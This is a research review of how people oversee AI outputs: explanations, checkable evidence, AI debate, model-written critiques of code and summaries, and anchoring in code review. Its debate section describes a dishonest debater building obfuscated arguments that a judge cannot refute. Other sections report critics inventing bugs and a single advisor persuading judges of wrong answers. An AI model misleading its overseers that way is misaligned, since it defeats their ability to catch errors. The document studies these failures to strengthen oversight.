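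Jain and colleagues judged the AI by its final verdict, but people in the quotes group never saw that verdict. The AI may have picked a good quote and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it, while a person who reads only the quote can still draw the right one. This may be why the quotes did no harm, and it suggests that an overseer should look at an AI's evidence before its conclusion.

### Explanations with the sources one click away

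In a newer experiment, explanations did not clearly increase over-reliance when people could easily check them against their sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI got wrong. For each claim, people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open two source documents with a click. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty.

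The explanations cited the documents by number, so a reader could check them against the source. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI labeled this false and explained that, according to the first document, the claim misrepresented a quotation about badly placed windmills.

| Explanation | Used the AI's verdict when right | Used the AI's verdict when wrong | Share of people who opened all the documents |
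|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict (p = 0.16), but the results don't rule out a modest increase in over-reliance. When people saw reasons for the verdict, the rough 95% interval for the change in over-reliance ran from a decrease of 4 percentage points to an increase of 12, and it would be wider if some people are generally more trusting than others. People with explanations were also much less likely to open all the documents, which could matter more when the AI makes subtler mistakes.

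Access to the documents may explain why Warren's participants relied on wrong verdicts less than Si's did, but every group had access, so Warren's team couldn't test this. The option to do more research could also explain the difference, because it let Warren's participants turn down a verdict without calling it wrong, while Si's had to choose between true and false.

People will use evidence if it is easy to reach. In this experiment, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% clicked links to outside sources. In their own trial sessions, people focused so much on the documents that they often ignored the AI. The team then added a time limit and asked people whether they would use the AI's verdict, instead of whether the claim was true.

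### Concreteness or checkability?

These results suggest that an aid helps people catch errors when they can check it easily, and that being concrete is not enough. The clearest evidence comes from the mazes, where directions such as "left, left, up, right" were as concrete as a line on the maze and gave the same steps, but only the line reduced over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that, across the wider field, explanations rarely help a person and an AI working together do better than either alone, because they rarely let people verify the answer.

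Besides being easy, a check has to be likely to fail when the answer is wrong. It's easy to see that two gulls look alike, but they will look alike whether or not the AI has named the right species. Checking whether a path crosses a wall can expose a wrong answer, as can checking whether a word-for-word quote contradicts a claim. Reading a fluent account of the AI's reasoning often won't. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision.

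By this standard, "aa_bb_cc" is a useful failing input for the underscore function, which returns "True" for it. An example of an overdose that looks like an ordinary dose isn't useful, however specific the patient's details are. A quote from the prescribing guide would be less concrete but more useful for catching the overdose.

None of these experiments gave one group a failing input and another an explanation, so the comparison with counterexamples rests on this reasoning and on the small groups who saw the blue path or the AI's past failures. Most participants were crowd workers or students, and the AI systems were wrong far more often than an overseer would usually expect, mostly between 20% and 50% of the time. The error rate matters if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Suppose each check takes a minute and always reveals a mistake if there is one. A reviewer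 then finds a mistake every two and a half minutes on average if 40% of answers are wrong, but only every 50 minutes if 2% are, and many reviewers will stop checking long before that. If an aid cuts each check to five seconds, the reviewer finds a mistake about every four minutes even at the 2% rate.

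## Do critiques and debates help human judges find specific errors?

Checking takes much less work when someone else has already found the suspicious part. A critique names a flaw, and a debate gives an opponent a reason to look for one. In experiments, critiques written by AI models helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, but some of the flaws described in the critiques didn't exist. Debates have helped human judges in some trials but not others, and how much they appear to help depends heavily on what the comparison group saw.

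### Reducing a dispute to one claim

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which side gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debaters can also respond to each other's objections, unlike the two opposing explanations in Si's fact-checking experiment, which never responded to each other.

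Suppose a traveller asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to settle one fact about passports instead of comparing every destination. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this kind of debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

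They also show how a debate could settle a count that the judge can't do. In a small version of their example, Alice claims that there are 19 prime numbers from 0 to 63, when there are really 18. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to say how many primes each half of the range contains. Her two figures must add up to 19, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue until one number is left for the judge to test.

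| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 56 to 63 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 to 63 | 2 | 1 |
| 62 to 63 | 1 | 0 |
| 63 | 1 | 0 |

After six splits, Alice is claiming that 63 is prime, and the judge can refute her by dividing 63 by 7. For a million numbers, about 20 splits would be enough. The debate ends with a single case that anyone can check, much like a counterexample.

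Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous amount of time. They regard this as an analogy and leave open whether debate works with human judges. The judge in their experiment was an image classifier that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

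### When the opponent can't find the mistake

Bob can win only if he knows which half is wrong. Suppose he is sure that the total is 18 but can't count the primes in any smaller range. If he guesses at each split, his chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 64.

The obfuscated-arguments problem appeared when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which nearly every step was correct. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the incorrect step, and could only insist that there was one.

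A dishonest debater can make the same accusation against a long, sound argument. The judge then has two complicated arguments and a vague accusation against each, and checking a few steps seldom helps. If one of an argument's 100 steps is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

For example, a quick test can prove that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Someone could argue that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none from X upwards, so it must be prime. At least one of these claims is false, but finding which could be as hard as factoring the number.

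A failing input can sometimes avoid the problem because it refutes the conclusion without anyone having to find the bad step, as with the Jacobian conjecture. But a wrong answer to a single physics question isn't a claim about a whole class of inputs, so there may be no failing input to find.

Theorists have proposed debate rules that would make obfuscation less rewarding. One set, Brown-Cohen and others' prover-estimator debate, aims to reduce the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

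### Critiques of summaries

Experiments on critiques need only one side of a debate. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to find flaws in summaries. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer "should mention that the setting is a video game".

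The researchers asked paid reviewers to list every flaw they could find in summaries of long passages. Reviewers who also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit, listed about 50% more flaws. But a longer list could include more false criticisms, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. The writer of each summary then judged whether reviewers had found that flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid.

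| Result for the deliberately flawed summaries | No help | With the model's critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The 18-point gain in planted flaws found is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so reviewers don't seem to have accepted the model's suggestions blindly. Even with help, they missed more than half of the planted flaws.

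Saunders and colleagues told reviewers to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which may have made the critiques more useful than they would be elsewhere. A reviewer who hasn't read the whole passage can easily miss a problem that appears in the model's critique. Someone who must read everything anyway, such as a lawyer checking a contract, might gain less from critiques.

These critiques were written claims that a reviewer had to check against the passage. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a critique identifies one exact failure. In one task, the answer to 505,579 + 900,050 was given as 1,505,629, and the critique was that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. In another, the model had to choose values that satisfied a list of logical conditions, and the critique was a condition that those values violated. These tasks would have suited a comparison between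 exact failures and general criticism, but a program, rather than people, judged the critiques.

### Critiques of code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to Python code from ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them, then trained a critic called CriticGPT to comment on suspicious lines. Other contractors reviewed the faulty code, either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program.

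CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries. Contractors using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than they did alone. They also reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided contractors.

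The researchers also tested reviews on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a person had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of unaided contractors 63% of the time. They preferred reviews that contractors wrote with CriticGPT's help to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time.

Critiques that listed more problems caught more real bugs but also invented more. To control this, the team had software generate 28 possible critiques and choose the one with the highest total:

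total = predicted quality + bonus × number of flagged passages

A larger bonus produces a longer critique. The researchers couldn't say which bonus size would help reviewers most, because that depends on how much harm a false report does compared with a missed bug.

False reports would probably make up a larger share of CriticGPT's comments in ordinary use, because every program in the main tests contained a known bug. CriticGPT flagged about four passages per program. If it did the same for ten programs and only one had a serious bug, 39 of its 40 comments would be about something else, even if it found that bug. Reviewers who read many such comments might start to skip them.

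### Claims without a failing input

In its published examples, CriticGPT criticizes particular lines but gives no specific failing inputs. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly commented that this was insecure and that users could exploit it with "symlinks" (shortcuts to other files) or "by naming directories similarly".

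One failing input is "/safedir2/passwords.txt", which begins with the right characters but is in another folder. CriticGPT described this kind of input without giving an example, so a reviewer who doubted the comment had to write a test. Experienced programmers could do this quickly, but many overseers couldn't.

CriticGPT also flagged the same program for opening files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else. No input could show this to be a bug unless the task changed. Requiring a failing input with every reported bug could therefore filter out some invented ones, though it would also remove valid comments about code that works but is hard to maintain.

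Being specific may also help raters agree. The raters agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but agreed more when the researchers had specified a known bug.

### Do critiques lead to better decisions?

Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee that people make better decisions. McAleese and colleagues tested decisions directly by showing contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one correct and one wrong. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose and couldn't run the code. Critiques of both solutions from an early critic didn't significantly improve their choices.

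The researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool people, and their critic usually couldn't find the bugs either. Wen's experiment was similar, in that training selected programs whose faults escaped simple tests. A stronger critic might have helped, but the result shows that a critic can do well on planted bugs and still be of little use on the convincing mistakes that matter most.

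Another test suggested that critiques also help outside programming. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one person had already rated as flawless. Second reviewers who saw a critique reporting a problem agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated as flawless. CriticGPT probably found some real problems, but the two sets of answers may have differed, and there was no independent answer key to show when a critique had misled a reviewer.

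Newer critics can investigate before they comment. OpenAI gave a later code reviewer access to the whole code repository and let it run code. The company reports that this improved both recall (the share of real bugs the reviewer found) and precision (the share of its reports that were right). Running code may explain part of the gain in precision, because the reviewer can look for a failing input and drop a suspected bug that it can't confirm.

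*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that this reviewer now checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions have been positive. As with the tools in earlier sections, positive reactions don't show that people made better decisions. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, names over-reliance by developers as a new risk.

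### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Most early debate trials with human judges used reading-comprehension questions. Parrish and others found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a passage. Michael and others later let debaters read a text that was hidden from the judge, and judges did better with a debate than with a single advisor. Khan and others also found that debate helped judges, and that it worked better when the debaters were more persuasive.

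Khan's debaters could use quotations that software had verified word for word against the text. This addresses a condition that Irving and colleagues set for debates about material too large for the judge to read, which is that whatever a debater reveals from it "cannot be a lie". A debater can still mislead by quoting one sentence and leaving out the next, but then the opponent can quote the missing sentence. In Jain's fact-checking experiment, selected quotes also helped inexperienced people without making them measurably worse when the AI was wrong.

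These trials may be more informative about finding evidence than about judging it. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. An overseer with a short program on the screen can likewise see all of it. The experiments with hidden passages may be a better guide for someone responsible for a 500-page file, who has the text but no time to read it.

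### Debate against a single advisor

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial using claims that people could already have strong opinions about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. In the comparison condition, one copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned at random. Judges could ask questions in both conditions.

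| Condition | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single advisor, all sessions | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single advisor arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Single advisor arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows, which combine subgroups that the researchers reported separately, show why debate did better overall. A single advisor was very persuasive whether it was right or wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. Judges with mainstream views ended up 15 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after talking to an advisor. For sceptical judges, the gap was 5 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

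The advisor was easy to beat because it was wrong about half the time. If judges trusted a more accurate advisor as much as they trusted this one, it would lead to more correct decisions than debate once it was right on more than about 70% of claims (0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 37 ≈ 70). But when the advisor was wrong, judges would still give the wrong final answer 63% of the time, compared with 30% after a debate. Si's experiment found the same trade-off between explanations and source passages, with a similar break-even point.

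In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic advisor. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Everyone could talk to the model, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments didn't help overall, although people who read them did better on questions the model got wrong. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

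### A gain that started below chance

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), people judged statements about ten unfamiliar technologies. For example, they decided whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only paid for early research. They chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group talked to a single advisor, and a third group read a debate but then answered a question about a related subtopic.

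| Condition | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.61% | 0.028 |
| Single advisor | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.56% | 58.43% | 1.0 |

The first two p-values compare people's answers before and after. The third compares the final answers with guessing, because people answered a different question after the debate. All three include a correction for the number of tests.

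The improvement after debates is statistically significant, but that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debates had only confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debates and 53 after. Getting 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.18) or than the single-advisor group's final result (p ≈ 0.25). Debate may well have helped, but we can't conclude from this trial that it made people reliable judges.

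The results don't establish that the benefit carried over to related subtopics. Carro and colleagues suggest that it did, because the two debate groups reached almost the same final accuracy. But the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from 15 percentage points worse to 13 points better, and the related-question group didn't score significantly above chance. Transfer matters for judging how far a fault extends, because a person who learns that one claim is false may still believe others based on the same mistake.

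Combining several people's answers looked more promising. When the researchers used a group's majority vote after a debate as its decision, accuracy rose from 43.06% to 62.50% (p = 0.028), though the starting accuracy was again below chance. Discussing the question with other judges after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy further.

### When the judge is also a model

Experiments with AI judges are larger and cheaper, but their results may not apply to people. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, but didn't significantly help most other models in the same setting.

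Elasky and colleagues also used only model judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second model, the critic, argued for or against it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five combinations of models. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message.

In those three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. Critics gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the code failed, and judges usually checked it. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it. One of these judges showed signs of checking in 67% to 82% of the correct decisions the researchers reviewed when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one.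 A critique can therefore make a model judge check less, although nobody has shown the same effect in people.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced debate with a procedure in which two AI advisors look for the exact point on which they disagree and may change their minds. Model judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with standard debate. The gain may not come entirely from reducing disputes to one checkable claim, because the advisors can also settle the dispute before the judge decides. According to Jiang and colleagues, the result then depends mainly on the advisors rather than on the judge's ability. The procedure also assumes that the advisors are generally honest, which an overseer may not be able to take for granted.

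### Concrete failures and general arguments

None of these experiments gave one group of judges a critique with a failing input and another group the same critique without it. In such an experiment, every judge could read that the "/safedir" program's path check is insecure, and only half would also see that "/safedir2/passwords.txt" passes the check. Elasky's critics sometimes supplied failing inputs, but the researchers didn't control which judges received them. The debate trials mix even more kinds of help. A judge who changed their mind about masks might have responded to a cited study, a good rebuttal, or just learning that there was another side.

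## Does pointing at one fault stop reviewers from finding others?

An aid that reveals one fault could do more harm than good if reviewers then stop looking for others. This would be a form of anchoring, which means giving too much weight to whatever one saw first. Code reviewers tend to focus on the issues raised in the comments they receive, but the experiments so far don't clearly show that this makes them miss faults they would otherwise have found. The evidence for missed faults is stronger in radiology, although later studies have been less consistent than the first ones.

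### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, review small Java or Python programs such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers planted 48 issues across 12 programs. One program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. Other issues included duplicated code and comments that didn't match what the program did. The researchers avoided bugs that reviewers would spot very easily, such as ones that crash the program.

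The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. Reviewers in the first condition had no aid. Those in the second started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, edit or delete its comments. Those in the third started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told reviewers that a machine had produced it.

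| Measure | No aid | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues supplied at the start (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Different lines with a comment, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
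| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review (average, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average. The figure calculated from the table is 81%, probably because the 89% average counts every review equally, regardless of how many issues the review contained.

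GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, yet people who started from them found no more than people who started from nothing. The unaided group found 50%. If the aided reviewers had searched as well and kept every correct GPT-4 comment, their reviews would have contained about 71% of the planted issues (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.42), assuming they and GPT-4 found issues independently. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's review biased the reviewers, who added hardly any planted issues to the ones it listed.

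The same result could occur if GPT-4 mostly listed issues that developers notice anyway, since its review would then add little even for someone who searched as hard as before. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how often each group found the issues that GPT-4 missed, but the paper gives detection rates only for all the planted issues combined. The sample was also small. The published model implies a 95% interval for the effect of GPT-4's review that runs from halving the odds of finding an issue to doubling them.

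The evidence about where people looked has a similar weakness. Individual reviewers commented on about as many lines in each condition, but the unaided reviewers together commented on more distinct lines. Some of that gap would appear however widely the aided reviewers searched, because those who keep the same supplied comments comment on the same lines.

Seeing four real issues in the complete review at the start doesn't seem to have reduced the number of further issues reviewers reported. The programs had about four planted issues each, so unaided reviewers found about two of them, which leaves 5.7 others out of the 7.7 they reported. Reviewers with the complete review reported 9.6 issues, which leaves 5.6 after subtracting the four they were shown. This comparison is rough because it mixes averages with a median, and the further issues may have been less serious.

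GPT-4's help looked weakest on severity. Two outside developers rated issues from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (serious enough to block the change). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues averaged 1.6. The researchers therefore conclude that its reviews led people to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the small gap between 1.8 and 1.6 is weak evidence of a real difference.

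All of these aids were written comments attached to lines of code. Most of the planted issues (78% in Java and 64% in Python) concerned structure, documentation and similar matters, so failing inputs could have exposed only a minority of them. A failing input also doesn't point to a line. This might make reviewers less likely to focus on one cause than a comment would, or it might hold their attention longer because they have to trace the failure themselves. Students who saw minimal counterexamples sometimes made repairs that were too narrow, but this shows a mistake in fixing one fault and doesn't show that they stopped looking for others. We can still only infer whether counterexamples cause anchoring in code review.

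### A comment about one kind of bug

Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested more directly whether a comment about one bug makes people miss another. They recruited 85 people online, mostly professional programmers, to each review one of two short changes to Java code. Each change contained three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. Half the reviewers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers recorded which reviewers found the other two bugs.

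The comment on the first change was about a parameter that would crash the program if it were null, Java's value for "no object". Reviewers seldom check for this because they expect the calling code to prevent it. The comment on the second change was about a wrong result in an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for.

| Bug in the comment | Bug left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it | p-value |
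|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null parameter | Same kind | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | below 0.001 |
| Null parameter | Other kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | 0.275 |
| Wrong result | Same kind | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 0.344 |
| Wrong result | Other kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.73 |

The comment about null made reviewers far more likely to find the second null bug, because it gave those who had not thought of checking for null a reason to do so. The comment about a wrong result made no clear difference, perhaps because reviewers were already looking for such bugs. Spadini and colleagues therefore describe comments as reminders of bugs that reviewers would otherwise overlook.

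The trial doesn't rule out that pointing at one fault makes reviewers miss others. Reviewers who saw a comment found the other kind of bug less often in both changes. Pooled across the two, the drop was about 10 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from a 30-point drop to a 9-point gain. A real drop from 82% to 67% would matter to an overseer, though Spadini and colleagues argue that a larger sample would at most reveal a trivial effect.

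Even so, the comments didn't reduce the total number of bugs people found. In the first change, people with the comment found an average of 1.29 of the two remaining bugs, compared with 0.94 for people without it. In the second, the averages were 1.05 and 0.96. These totals weight all bugs equally, so a comment about a minor bug could still do more harm than good if it leads the reviewer to miss a serious one.

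A comment that a parameter could be null also nearly gives the reviewer a failing input, since they can pass null and watch the program crash. Spadini's trial is therefore somewhat better evidence about counterexamples than Tufano's.

Reviewers can focus on one part of the code even when no comment points them there. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan and others changed the order in which 106 developers and students saw the files in a code change. According to Tufano and colleagues, people were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. A fair test of an aid therefore has to compare it with ordinary reviewing, where attention is already uneven.

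### Finding one abnormality and missing the next

After finding one abnormality in an image, a radiologist becomes more likely to miss another. Radiologists have studied this problem, called satisfaction of search, for over 50 years. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that these misses can account for up to a third of certain errors in reading images.

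The standard experiment uses two copies of a chest X-ray that shows a real abnormality. Researchers add an artificial nodule, a small spot, to one copy. If readers do worse at detecting the real abnormality in that copy, the nodule must be responsible. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) found that readers did substantially worse when the nodule was present, in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*.

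Later experiments didn't always reproduce the effect. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* quotes a later study by Berbaum's group in which the effect was not statistically significant when the analysis covered every case. The effect also seems to have changed. According to *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017), the early studies with film found a loss of accuracy, while recent ones found a shift in the threshold for reporting an abnormality.

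A shift in threshold means readers report less of everything. Suppose a radiologist normally reports 70 of 100 real abnormalities and 20 of 100 harmless shadows. If each image also contained a nodule, those figures might fall to 60 and 13. The radiologist can still tell abnormalities from shadows about as well, but is more reluctant to report either. If overseers behave the same way, someone who has already reported one serious fault may notice a second suspicious detail and decide it isn't worth raising. Asking overseers to report every doubt, however small, might then help more than asking them to search longer.

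The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Psychologists have reproduced the effect with people searching for the letter T among shapes like the letter L. Adamo and colleagues compare four ways of analysing one such data set, measuring the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results.

| Rate of finding a faint T, after the researchers... | Cohen's d |
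|---|---|
| Compared pairs in which people found the dark T, first or second, with a faint T alone | 0.93 |
| Counted only pairs in which people found the dark T first | 1.63 |
| Did the same, but with matching images for the faint T alone | 1.50 |
| Compared the result with the rate expected if finding one T didn't affect the other | 0.95 |

All four results are statistically significant and large, but the second method exaggerates the effect. Suppose people find the faint T 90% of the time in easy images and 50% of the time in hard ones, or 70% on average. In the easy images, they will often see the faint T before the dark one, and the second method excludes those cases. The remaining images are mostly hard, so the success rate falls towards 50% even if finding the dark T did no harm. An experiment on code review would have the same bias if it counted only reviewers who found the obvious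 bug first.

Giving up early, which the name "satisfaction of search" suggests, explains only some of the misses. In one experiment that Adamo and colleagues describe, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In the letter searches, people never looked at about half of the targets they missed. People who searched for less time after their first find did miss more. *Satisfaction of search*, a newer experiment with a task modelled on reading medical images, also linked missed second targets to stopping early.

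In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed the second target less often if it resembled the first, and least often if the two were identical. This fits Spadini's finding that a comment about null helped people find another null bug. So after being shown one fault, reviewers are probably most likely to miss the faults that least resemble it.

These results support the idea that finding one fault can interfere with finding the next, but the effect may be larger or smaller for code or written advice. A radiologist scans an image in seconds or minutes, while a code reviewer reads in sequence and can run the program. Most of the readers also found the first abnormality themselves, rather than having an aid point it out.

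### Looking longer at code with an AI label

Labelling something as AI-written can also direct attention. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

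Participants looked longer at a passage when it had the label. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages but reached 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line passage. Shorter eye movements suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming, but the length of participants' eye movements didn't change, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time without reviewing more thoroughly. Many participants believed they had been more thorough.

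The label named an AI as the code's author, put a coloured highlight around the code, and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code. Reviewers might pay more attention to a highlighted passage with a description of its purpose, whoever wrote it.

The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure whether people found them. Looking longer might have helped, since Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. But the radiologists' eye movements show that people can look at a problem without recognising it. The researchers also compared only the labelled passages with their unlabelled versions, so we don't know whether the extra time people spent on labelled passages meant less time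 on the rest of the file.

### Trusting the system less, but no more wisely

Seeing a failure can also change how people treat everything else the system produces. In *To Err Is AI!* (Bharos, 2022), 234 people judged whether reviews were deceptive, with advice from an AI system. Partway through, some of them did a debugging exercise in which they checked the coloured highlights the system used to explain its advice, corrected the ones they thought were wrong, and then saw how well they had done. Bharos hoped this would teach people when to trust the system.

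People relied on the system less after the exercise, but not more appropriately. Bharos suggests that seeing the system's weaknesses early may have made them reluctant to rely on it. People's confidence in their own judgment also depended on the AI's advice, so that confidence is a poor guide to when they should overrule the AI.

Relying less on an AI system can make an overseer's decisions worse. Suppose the system is right on 80 of 100 cases, and an overseer accepts 90% of its answers regardless of whether they are right. The overseer then accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, making 74 good decisions. If seeing a striking failure makes the overseer accept only 70% of answers, still without telling right from wrong, they accept 56 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones. They catch four more errors but also reject 16 more right answers, so the number of good decisions falls to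 62. This could still be worthwhile if errors are dangerous and rejecting an answer only means getting a second opinion.

In Chen's experiment, by contrast, people who saw the AI fail on two cases similar to the current one usually rejected its wrong answer, and they didn't become worse overall at accepting right ones. The debugging exercise taught people that the system makes mistakes, but apparently not which answers to doubt. Overseers who see a failing input may need to know which kinds of input it represents, or they may distrust all of the system's answers.

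### What companies' own data can show

Laboratory reviewers work on unfamiliar code with little at stake, so data from ordinary work would be a useful check on laboratory findings. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial at Google. In July 2023, the company gave about half of its developers access to AutoCommenter, an AI system that comments on code changes. The comments concern recommended practices, such as how to name things or document a function, and link to the relevant guideline.

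The researchers found no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how many rounds of comments there were. Developers wrote code slightly faster. The team concluded that the system had no adverse effects and released it to everyone.

The trial was large and randomized, so it is good evidence that the comments didn't slow reviews much on average. But the reported results don't include how many faults reviewers missed, so they don't show whether the comments drew attention away from other problems. Review times can't answer that question, because a distracted reviewer might approve a faulty change in the usual time.

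At the settings Google chose, AutoCommenter also commented on only about 3.9% of changed files. If each of those files took 10% longer to review, the average time per file would rise by only about 0.4%. Each review also involves at least two developers, who could have been in different halves of the trial, and this would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

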